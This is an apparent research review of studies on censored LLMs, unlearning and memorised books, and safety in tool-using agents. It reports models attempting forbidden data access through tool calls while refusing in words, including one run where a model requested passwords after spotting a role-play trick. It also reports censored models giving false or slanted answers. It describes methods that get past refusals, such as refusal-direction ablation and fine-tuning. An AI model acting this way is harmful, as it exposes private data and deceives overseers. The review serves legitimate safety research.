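In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured this knowledge directly. Most earlier studies of hidden knowledge trained a model to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. Such artificial secrets may be unusually easy to find, so the team used models that their own developers had censored.

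The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. They asked Qwen3-32B each question five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the main test. Because refusals got a middling score, this selection favoured questions that drew false answers over questions the model always refused. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers, and another model verified the facts.

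The team then tried several ways to draw out the truth without supplying any information about the censored topics. They collected ten answers per question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it.

| Method | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 76.1% | 26.9% |
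| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Truthful answers on other subjects in the prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Plain text continuation, without the chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Fine-tuning nearly tripled the number of facts recovered from the smaller model. The fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the facts must have been in the model already. Larger models gave similar results. Removing the chat format raised recovery from 41.3% to 91.7% in MiniMax-M2.5 and from 39.5% to 80.5% in Qwen3.5-397B. Examples of truthful answers raised it from 26.1% to 92.0% in DeepSeek-R1.

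These percentages probably overstate what each model had stored, because some facts are easy to guess. For example, one of the facts for a question about violence in a Hong Kong metro station in August 2019 is that large protests were taking place that year. The study doesn't include a baseline from a model that had never read about the subject. But guessing probably doesn't explain why recovery rose so much on the same questions.

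It is less clear why the methods work. Filling the prompt with random conversations also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more truthful, so the truthful examples may help mainly by making the prompt unlike the ones used in censorship training. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data written by a Western model helped too, but fine-tuning on the same questions with a DeepSeek model's answers did not. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating a different kind of assistant rather than from learning to be honest.

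Letting the model write the user's next message had revealed secrets in artificially trained models, but here it lowered recovery in Qwen3-32B to 53.6%. So a method that works on an implanted secret may fail on a behaviour that a developer trained into a commercial model.

### Whether a model can detect its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own falsehoods. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on truthful answers and accuracy on untruthful ones, so guessing gives 50%. They excluded answers that their measures of honesty classified inconsistently.

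| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the answer as if another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe trained on unrelated statements | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The smaller model could usually identify a false answer when it seemed to come from someone else. When asked about its own answers, it did worse than guessing, flagging inaccuracies in 51.6% of the truthful ones but only 20.5% of the untruthful ones. As with GLM-Z1's two languages, the information was available, but whether the model used it depended on the context.

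A detector could also succeed by recognising official phrasing, without any information about what is true. This is less likely for the probe. It was trained on identical true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, so political wording could not have separated the two groups.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on answers to the same 90 questions. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. This result looks far better than the earlier probe's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the newer test used only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

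### When slanted answers replace refusals

Frank also compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the 16 Chinese questions. An automated judge rated each answer on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (repeats Communist Party talking points and denies established facts). Refusals didn't count towards the average rating.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
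| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Refusals rose, then fell from 25% to 0%, or from four to none. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Slant was already near the maximum in Qwen3-8B, so the main change was that the newer models also gave slanted answers to the questions Qwen3-8B had refused. However, the judge considered two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers close to refusals.

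Frank's other results are reasons for caution about both columns. In a wider survey, the model Kimi-K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics more than comparable Western ones, by 88 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind but only 9 points with 32. The judge used for the slant scores labelled 45% of a different set of answers as evasive, while a human rater labelled 16%. The scores may therefore exaggerate how slanted the answers were, although the same judge rated answers about comparable Western events as almost entirely neutral.

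A larger study found a similar shift. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of Qwen models that accept images as well as text, with 2,412 responses from each. Across the generations, the share of responses that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%, while refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and 4.6%. Some of the slanted responses described a column of tanks as a "military parade" or a detention camp as a training centre.

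Three human experts checked a sample of 200 responses from the whole study. A majority of the experts agreed with 86% of the main automated judge's decisions to flag a response as slanted, but the judge flagged only 44% of the responses that a majority considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher. But the experts often disagreed with one another about slant, and the four models differed in size and design as well as in training. Typical responses also became about four times as long, which makes a slanted phrase more likely to appear in them.

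Neither study shows that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with propaganda. Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested, including the two from outside China, gave slanted answers more often in Chinese than in English. They acknowledge that this finding can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training. Comparing each base model with its assistant version would help separate them. The trend also may not hold for larger models, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods than smaller ones.

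Counting refusals would miss the change, whatever its cause. A keyword detector in Yang and colleagues' study found 73% of explicit refusals but only 4.6% of slanted answers. Omissions can be just as hard to see. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but 11.1% of its valid answers contained none of the topic's keywords, even though its reasoning did.

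An intervention meant to reduce censorship can mislead in the same way. When Casademunt and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B without its refusal direction, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, which looks like almost complete success if only refusals are counted. The average answer also mentioned more of the listed facts, up from 14.1% to 24.5%, but the share of answers with at least one falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%.

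## Whether removed knowledge and memorised text are still stored

Censored models often still hold the facts that their developers trained them not to state. Unlearning has the harder goal of removing the knowledge altogether.

### The ideal of a model that never saw the data

The most reliable way to remove knowledge or memorised text from a model is to repeat the training without the data it came from. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) call unlearning successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model with the aim of getting the same result.

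A model retrained without the removed data can still get some questions about it right, by luck or by guessing from related facts. An unlearned model should therefore match the retrained model's score rather than score zero. Getting every four-option question wrong would show that the answers were still stored, since random guessing gives 25%.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) set a stricter standard, which applies to the weights instead of the behaviour. They take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and all the training text had said so. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should carry no trace of which year was true. Write θ for the original weights, *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning and *Y* for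 the true answer. The standard is then

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so researchers have to look for traces indirectly.

A model can stop producing memorised text and still seem to retain traces of it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny network to memorise nine strings, and a second network on the same openings with a new continuation each time, so that it had no fixed strings to memorise. They then trained the first network to copy the second one's outputs. The first network's probability of producing a memorised string fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, and it predicted other text as well as before. But a probe for telling the memorised openings from similar ones still scored 92.2% on this network, compared with at most 66.1% on the second. This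 shows that the first network still treated those openings differently, but not that anyone could recover the strings.

### How unlearning methods work

Most methods start with a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step makes the text less likely. On its own, it tends to ruin the model. When Rupa and Andy applied it to Pythia-70M, a 70-million-weight model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts each token) on other text rose from 191 to 10,199.

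Gradient difference limits the damage by minimising

−*L*_forget + α*L*_retain

where each *L* is the average prediction error on one of the sets and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adapts DPO so that it needs only rejected answers. Its push weakens once an answer has become unlikely, so it usually does less harm than gradient ascent.

Some methods train the model to replace the old answer with something else, such as a wrong answer or "I don't know". Others change the model's activations. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), for example, disturbs the activations at chosen layers when the model reads material from the forget set, and is designed to keep them unchanged on other text.

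As with preference training, none of these objectives requires the weights to lose the information.

### The relearning test

If brief further training brings forgotten knowledge back, the model may have kept it, or the training may have taught it again. Earlier tests measured how many training steps or examples a model needed to recover the knowledge, but nobody knew how small that number had to be to suggest that the model had kept it.

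Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by training the unlearned model on most of the forgotten facts, chosen at random, and testing it on the rest. The facts had to be independent, so that learning some wouldn't help in guessing others. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help in working out when *Pac-Man* was released.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions on many subjects, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In each case they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

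recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, without correcting for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%, while guessing alone would give a rate of 36%. The unlearned model would still have regained about four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

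Deeb and Roger also checked the test, using invented people with random birth years. They trained a model that had never seen the birthdays on four fifths of them, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest. That is close to guessing, especially since they kept the best score from several training runs. They then taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and changed only the second half during unlearning, so the model certainly still held them. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. So the test can detect hidden knowledge and doesn't create much itself.

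The experiment on facts from pretraining did not have a model that had never seen the material. It relied instead on filtering out related questions, so the 88% figure is less certain than the birthday results.

When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on the birthdays and then unlearned them, RMU again had a high recovery rate. The rate was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate is hardly better than that of the model that had never seen them, so these two methods may have removed the facts. An earlier version of the experiment had found the opposite because a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays.

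This result suggests that success on popular benchmarks such as TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. TOFU is a set of questions about fictitious authors, and researchers first fine-tune a model on these authors and then try to make it forget them. Rupa and Andy found a related difference in Pythia-70M, where a probe that recognised texts memorised in pretraining did no better than chance, at nearly every layer, on a sentence they had added by fine-tuning.

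A failed relearning test doesn't prove that the facts were erased. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so recovering some facts wouldn't recover the others.

### When a secret comes back too easily

Rupa and Andy's relearning experiment shows what can go wrong without the right comparison. They trained a network of about 810,000 weights to complete a sentence with a secret, such as a five-digit number. They edited different parts of the network to suppress the secret, then trained each version on it again and counted the training steps until the secret's probability passed 90%.

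| Part of the network edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix, part of an attention layer | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Embeddings, which represent each token on input | 2 |

They conclude that a secret that returns in one step "was not removed". That may be true, but these results don't establish it. The training text contained the secret, and a network might learn a short string in one to three steps even without earlier training on it. The experiment needed a comparison network that had never learned the secret. The unedited network can't be that comparison because it already produced the secret almost every time. It is also puzzling that it still needed two steps.

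The last row adds to the doubt. Only setting the secret's embeddings to zero destroyed both the network's recall and the probe's ability to detect memorisation, yet a network with edited embeddings relearned the secret about as fast as the others.

A second experiment included a suitable comparison, a newly initialised network. Rupa and Andy trained both this network and the edited one on background text that never mentioned the secret. Over fifty steps, the probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.0026 for the edited network and below 0.016 for the new one. By this measure, the edited network was no closer to producing the secret than a network that had never seen it. But background text doesn't train a network to give the kind of answer it has learned to suppress, so this test is much less demanding than Deeb and Roger's.

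### Reading answers from the middle of a model

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) searched for forgotten answers without retraining the model. A model's final step, its decoder, turns the last activation into a score for every possible token. The team trained a separate decoder for each layer, starting from a copy of the model's own, to read whole answers from the middle of the network. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested it on the other 20%.

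They first prove that an output can conceal information that an activation contains. A model turns its scores *z* into probabilities as follows:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Adding the same number *c* to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(*c*), so the probabilities don't change. If moving an activation along some direction raises every score equally, information stored along that direction can't affect the output.

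This shows that such concealment is possible, but not that unlearning produces it. The theorem also compares unlike quantities. It measures what the output reveals about the answer to a given question, but what the activation reveals about answers across all questions. An activation that only records which question was asked is informative in the second sense, even in a model that never learned the answer.

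The experiments covered TOFU (400 questions about 20 fictitious authors), a set of BBC news articles with questions about them, and the biology questions from WMDP. On all three benchmarks, decoders at some inner layers recovered more than the models' answers revealed. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, models unlearned by three methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three. The paper plots the scores for each layer but doesn't tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

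The decoders may themselves have learned some of the answers. A decoder for Llama 2 7B, the model in the news experiments, has about 131 million weights, enough to memorise a few hundred answers. Testing on held-out questions helps, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and the paper doesn't report splitting them by author. In a random split, about 16 of each author's questions would go into training. A decoder could learn the author's name or genre from those and use it to answer the remaining four.

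The natural control is to train the same decoders on a model that was never trained on the fictitious authors. TOFU makes this unusually easy, because a model has no information about invented people until it is fine-tuned on them. The paper compares the unlearned models only with the model fine-tuned on all the authors, so it isn't clear how much of what the decoders recovered was in the unlearned models.

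Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran relearning tests, training each model briefly on part of the forget set. The scores below measure how closely the models' continuations matched the news articles. The original model scored 56.3.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
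| SAM, designed to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS, the team's own method | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Two of the models scored well above the original after retraining, so retraining must have taught them some of the text. The retraining passages came from the same forget set that the team used for testing. Without a model that had never read the articles to compare against, nobody can say how much of the recovery was new learning.

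### Unlearning the phrasing instead of the fact

Yoon and colleagues used a cleaner design to test what kind of training brings forgotten answers back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TOFU and then trained it to unlearn ten authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and a second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors.

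The first set contained the missing names, in questions such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the second set didn't. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a little training on the second set restored the names, but training on the first did not. The second set can't have taught the model those names, so they must still have been in its weights.

To find out why, the team divided each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. They compared the model's average prediction error on the two:

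loss ratio = *L*_phrasing / *L*_name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the phrasing more than the name. Questions of the same form about other authors restored the phrasing, and the forgotten names came back with it. Preference training that taught the model to refuse the questions was even easier to reverse this way.

These results also cast doubt on an earlier finding that forgotten knowledge returns mainly when the new training covers the same topic. When Yoon and colleagues repeated that comparison with an equal number of training steps for each topic, most of the difference disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored the old answers about as well as training on text about Harry Potter. However, that test measured how many words an answer shared with the original model's answer, so some of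 the recovery may have been in the phrasing rather than the facts.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activity *h* by the rate at which the answer's probability *P* changes with it:

influence = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*

If a method erased a fact, the neurons that had promoted the answer should lose their influence. With most of the methods tested, the larger change was in other neurons, which began to suppress the answer. The team calls these "spurious unlearning neurons" because they hide knowledge that the original neurons still support.

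### Methods that resist relearning

Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the method couldn't succeed by suppressing a single wording. With gradient ascent, the loss ratio then stayed near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. On questions about the retained authors, its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary gradient ascent.

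The new test may have been easier to pass, however, because the relearning questions kept their original wording and so now resembled the forget set much less. Their similarity in wording, which the team scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Questions about other facts, which had scored 0.23 against the target questions, had not restored the names even after ordinary unlearning. A stricter test would word the relearning questions like the paraphrases.

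Yang and colleagues designed SSIUU, a method that penalises any growth in the neurons working against an answer, so that unlearning weakens the neurons that support it. They tested it on facts about celebrities that the models had learned in pretraining. After unlearning, they retrained each model on 10% of the forget set and measured its accuracy on other forgotten facts, which had been 0% before retraining.

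| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 52.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 4.8% |

SSIUU did best, although NPO was close behind in Llama. On this benchmark, 33% counts as random performance, so only scores well above that are clear signs of recovery. The starting scores of 0% probably mean that the test was limited to questions each model had got wrong. In that case, a low score afterwards could mean either that the model has lost the answer or that it still avoids giving it. Some test sets also seem to have been tiny, since a score of 68.42% is what 13 correct answers out of 19 would give.

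PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, trains decoders on several layers and penalises the model for any information they can recover. On the news articles, it gave the lowest score after relearning, but on TOFU it only tied with NPO. The paper's introduction describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but in its results the model still answers 13.0% of questions correctly, down from 26.7%. When the team sampled 64 answers per question, at least one was correct for 73.7% of questions, compared with 84.3% for the original model. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, and testing a model that had never seen TOFU's fictional authors would show how many.

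A few methods make unlearned facts harder to recover. The strongest evidence for actual erasure is still Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays. The model had learned the birthdays only through fine-tuning, and the experiment included a model that had never been trained on them.

### How fine-tuning brought out memorised books

Memorised text is easier to test in one respect, because a model might guess a date correctly but not a page of a novel. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they fine-tuned three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, to write prose from plot summaries. They tested the models on 81 books by 47 authors, making 100 attempts at each excerpt. They then pooled the matches of five or more words and calculated how much of each book the matches covered.

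In one set of experiments, the team fine-tuned a model on an author's books, holding one out for testing, and recovered up to 60% of the held-out book by their measure. In another, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on books by 32 other authors, which gave the higher figures of 85–90%. The two experiments used different test books, so these figures don't show that Murakami's novels worked better for fine-tuning than an author's own. The second set of test books included bestsellers such as *Twilight*, and the team found that more popular books were generally easier to recover.

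Several comparisons suggest that the text came from earlier training. GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% when given the same summaries without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels drew out about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories drew out much less. The three companies' models also tended to reproduce the same books and the same words within them, as one would expect if they had trained on much of the same text.

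The length of the matches matters a great deal. In the Murakami experiments, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The longer runs therefore covered roughly 3% of the text on average. A few books were very different:

| Book | Model | Covered by runs of 5 or more words | Covered by runs of 50 or more words |
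|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

### The dispute over the book results

In September 2026, A. Feder Cooper published a critical reply, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, which disputes the coverage figures. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning could well reveal a great deal of memorised text. Cooper's earlier work had extracted the whole first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B.

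Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation. Five words can match by chance, and the summaries make this more likely. In Cooper's invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". A summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh gives a model nearly everything required to write the same eight words. Liu and colleagues discarded any run of five words that also appeared in the summary, but that wouldn't catch a sentence reassembled from shorter pieces. Cooper also found that 24 of 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20–51% but no run of more than 20 words from the excerpt the model was writing.

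Cooper argues that the control with machine-written stories was wrong to vary the fine-tuning data, and that the most useful control would test books published after the models' training, which they couldn't have memorised. After fine-tuning on the machine-written stories, GPT-4o's output covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3%. It is inconsistent to treat 19.4% as almost nothing in this control but as a fifth of a book elsewhere.

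Some of these criticisms seem to concern an earlier version of the paper. Cooper says it doesn't report how long the matches were, but one version breaks them down by length. That version also includes two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for those unrelated books. In both, the level of matching expected by chance is well below the main results. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, but text generated for a different book can't show how much a summary of the right book reveals.

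Liu and colleagues also found that, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. This makes it unlikely that the summaries explain the long passages. The result is only weak evidence about the short matches that make up most of the coverage, so the 85–90% figures remain doubtful as measures of how much the models had memorised. The 50-word figures are much more reliable, because 50 words exceeds the usual standard and a model would hardly ever produce a run that long by rearranging a summary.

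Cooper also separates memorisation and extraction from market substitution, the legal question of whether a copy could replace the original for a buyer. The experiments produced the equivalent of more than 24,000 books, and Cooper estimates that generating GPT-4o's share alone cost about $11,500. The matching passages were scattered through other text, and the researchers needed the original book both to write the summaries and to find the matches. This is a strong argument against the suggestion that readers could get books this way instead of paying for them, but it has no bearing on whether the text is in the weights.

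### Refusing to recite, rarely reciting and not storing

A model's refusal to recite a book shows only how it responds to that request. Sometimes something other than the model blocks the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with the book's title and a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a filter that checks the output against stored copies. Such a filter would work the same way however much the model had memorised.

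A low rate of recitation is stronger evidence, but the rate depends on the prompts and the number of attempts. Measuring only the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would have badly underestimated how much text its weights held. By the five-word measure, coverage reached 92.0% in the base model, with one run of 2,680 words. In the assistant version, it was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%, including for two French novels, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

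Failing to extract a text can't show that it is absent from the weights, which is a much stronger claim. As Cooper notes, a model may have memorised text that no known method can extract. A developer could support the claim that a book is absent by showing that neither the book nor any copy of it was in the training data. If the book was in the data, the developer would need to show that, under several kinds of prompting and retraining, the model recovers held-out passages no better than a model trained without the book.

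The distinction already matters in court. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court found no infringement in the UK because the image model Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of stored copies might have changed that result, and could expose developers to claims wherever they distribute a model. They also consider it important that the courts in two American cases about books saw no evidence of outputs that reproduced the originals. A filter that blocks such outputs would help a developer in cases like the American ones, but it would not affect whether the model stores copies, which was the issue in the English case.

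## Whether words and actions change together

Refusals, slanted answers and recited novels are all text, but many models can now also query databases, change files and send messages. A developer therefore needs to know whether training that changed a model's words also changed its actions.

### How one model writes both text and tool calls

A language model produces only tokens, even when it acts. To let it act, a developer lists the tools in the prompt and describes what each one does and what inputs it takes. The model can then write an ordinary reply or a tool call, such as a request for the patient records of a clinical trial, in a fixed format. Software around the model recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. The model continues from there and may make several calls before it writes a final reply.

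The same weights produce a model's text and its tool calls, so training on one may well affect the other, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. Preference training adjusts the probabilities of answers to the prompts in its data. If those prompts list no tools, the objective doesn't specify how tool calls should change. Qi and colleagues also found that safety training in two chat models mostly affected the first few words of an answer. This could matter when a model begins its answer with a tool call, because it has then acted before it writes any refusal.

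### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in February 2026 with simulated tools from six fields, including medicine, law and finance. Most requests were for data the model shouldn't access, and many used role-play or another trick. They ran each request under three sets of standing instructions. One was neutral, one added a reminder to check that an action is authorised, and one encouraged the model to call tools before answering. Including repetitions and some legitimate requests as controls, the study produced 17,420 usable runs.

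Cartagena and Teixeira scored words and calls separately. A run was safe in words if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. It was safe in action if the model attempted no forbidden call. The benchmark, called GAP, counts runs that were safe in words but not in action. Their share among written refusals is

(runs with a written refusal and a forbidden call) / (all runs with a written refusal)

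When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 wrote a refusal in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. With the authorisation reminder, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these rates describe the start of 2026.

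| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, with reminder | No forbidden call, tools encouraged | Written refusal and forbidden call, tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 8% |

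The table gives percentages of all runs with harmful requests. GPT-5.2's last figure is 28% rather than 79.3% because the model didn't refuse in writing in most of those runs.

These results don't show that GPT-5.2 announced a refusal and then acted against it, because the scoring used the reply that followed the last call. A model might have looked up the records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but doubt that such exploratory calls explain most cases, because with the authorisation reminder, 167 of the 219 runs that combined a refusal with a forbidden call involved only one such call. But a model that looked and then stopped would also make a single call and then refuse. They argue more convincingly that looking can itself be the violation, since a real query reaches the patient records whatever the model writes afterwards.

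The scoring may also have counted some failed attempts as refusals. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. If the model then wrote that it could not provide the records, it may have been reporting the block rather than refusing.

Another weakness is that avoiding tools counts as safe. With neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, which accounts for most of its 80% score. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11–24% were safe, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoidance rather than better judgement. That may be too harsh, since using no tools is often the right response to a harmful request. It would be a fault only if Claude also avoided tools when a request was legitimate. DeepSeek's score is more clearly misleading. Its share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50% when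 the instructions encouraged tool use, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind, which nobody has explained.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly changed the words. The separation can't be complete, because a few written sentences about authorisation raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 73%. Models can also act unsafely after noticing the danger. In one run, Claude identified a role-play trick in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission.

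### Whether the model still recognises harm

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) studied how the presence of tools affects what happens inside eight open-weight models. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use tools, and changed the setting step by step. Telling a model to act as an agent, without giving it any tools, had no consistent effect. Listing the tools lowered refusals in every model, even when the prompt asked for an answer in prose. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the tasks in conversation, 55.1% once the prompt listed the tools and 9.6% when told to use them. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell much less, from 93.5% to 87.1% and then 78.0%.

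A language model judged the replies in the conversational settings, while in the tool settings the researchers checked whether the tested model made the calls each task required. A tested model that tried to help but made the wrong call could therefore look as if it had refused, which would make the fall in refusals look smaller than it was.

The models still represented harm when tools were present. A direction computed from harmful and harmless conversations also separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But for requests at the same position along a harm direction, the models refused more readily in conversation than with tools, and the difference was greatest for the requests that scored as least harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools raise the level of harm at which a model refuses.

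That conclusion depends on positions along the harm direction being comparable with and without tools. Adding tools shifted the activations along this direction, though no more than along random directions. The same position may therefore reflect a different level of perceived harm when tools are present, just as a probe's old cutoff can become wrong after further training.

The harm signal also relied on partly different neurons in the two settings. In seven of the models, silencing the neurons that contributed most in one setting weakened the signal there more than silencing the other setting's top neurons did. The analysis didn't carry over to the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, in which only some parts of the network process each token. The researchers didn't test models with extended reasoning switched on.

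### Whether the text-refusal direction governs calls

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided the GAP benchmark's timing problem by running each request both with and without tools. They measured how often a model made an unsafe tool call on harmful requests that it refused in chat. They also computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and tested it by ablating it in chat and by restoring its component in the tool runs to its chat value.

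| Model | Chat refusals followed by an unsafe call in the matching tool run | Refusals in chat, before and after ablation | Unsafe calls stopped by restoring the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 71% → 59% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 66% → 100% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 68% → 33% | 34% |

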